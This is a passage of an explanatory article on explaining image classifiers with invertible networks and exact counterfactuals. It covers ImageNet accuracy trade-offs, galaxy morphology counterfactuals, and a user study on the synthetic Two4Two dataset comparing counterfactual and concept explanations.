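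On ImageNet, Mackowiak and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76.27% with no weight on modelling the images to 67.30% with the most weight they tried in a classifier. In return, the model can be explained in several ways without an extra method. The distance between two class centres shows how easily the model confuses those classes. For a tabby and a tiger cat, it implies about 20% uncertainty in choosing between them. A class probability can also be split into contributions from different parts of the picture. For one bird, the head was evidence for a limpkin and the feathers for an eagle or vulture.

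The probability the model assigns to an image can also indicate that the input is unusual. With a low weight on separation, the model detected many kinds of corrupted photograph, but it didn't classify them any better than a ResNet did.

Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2024) give up exact inversion in *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, which sorts 17,736 galaxy images into ten shapes. An encoder compresses each image into a code with two parts. An invertible network classifies the image using the first part, and the second part, meant for features unrelated to the class, goes straight to a decoder. To make a counterfactual, they move the classifier's features across a decision boundary, invert the invertible network, and decode the result together with the unchanged second part.

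The classifier is about 80% accurate overall, but only 41% on disturbed galaxies. Its counterfactuals turn round galaxies into elongated ones, as expected. Counterfactuals between different kinds of spiral galaxy, though, look almost the same as the originals, because the encoder has removed the fine structure of the arms.

Cao and colleagues also conclude from the unchanged background that the encoder has separated the two kinds of feature correctly. The background is weaker evidence than it seems. They display the original image plus the difference between two decoded images, so any background detail that the decoder loses from both still appears unchanged. The displayed image is also not a decoder output, so it won't necessarily be classified as intended.

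### Do exact counterfactuals help people?

Sixt and colleagues tested whether their counterfactuals, which have an exact effect on the score, help people understand a classifier. They built Two4Two, a dataset of computer-generated animals made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has it moved outwards. Some animals are in between and equally likely to be either. Among these, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helps to classify them. Block shape correlates with leg position in the clear cases but adds no information in the ambiguous ones. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

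Their invertible classifier was 96.7% accurate. They measured which attributes it used by changing one at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its decisions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The background had nearly as large an effect as shape, but in no consistent direction. They counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

Changing the legs moved the features at an average angle of 79.9° to w, so only about 3% of the squared length of a typical change lay along w. The readout discarded the other 97%, even though it relied on the legs more than on any other attribute.

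In a first study, 43 people looked at example images sorted by score. Only 49% noticed that colour mattered, so there was room for a better method. The main study recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned 80 to each of three conditions:

- The baseline showed 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- The counterfactual condition had the same layout, but each row showed one animal changing as its features moved along w.
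- The concept condition showed example images with highlighted regions, based on patterns that an algorithm had found in a middle layer.

Everyone watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests, then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the share of correct answers in the 192 responses analysed.

| Attribute | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
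|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw concepts scored below the 50% that guessing would give. Many expected the highlighting to mark a relevant feature exactly, but it often covered the whole animal, so it could have referred to colour, shape or posture.

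Counterfactuals did not significantly improve the overall score (p = 0.441). They helped people notice the legs and the colour but made them worse at ruling out the background. These differences were statistically significant, though the researchers had not planned those tests in advance. The researchers also excluded 18 people from the counterfactual group and 9 from the baseline group for copied or badly confused answers. If the excluded people found counterfactuals especially hard to follow, leaving them out would make the method look better than it is.

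Participants made mistakes about the background because moving along w changed it slightly, by 0.045 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. The change they saw was real, and the image had exactly the stated score, but nothing in the picture showed how much of the change in score came from the background.

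An exact inverse guarantees which score a picture gets, but people still have to work out which visible changes matter. For this task, sorted examples worked about as well overall, and they can be made for any classifier. The result may differ for photographs, where people can't check five named attributes one by one.

The study tested only counterfactuals, so we don't know whether people would learn more from same-score images. A row of images in which the background changed a lot but the score didn't might have corrected the most common mistake.
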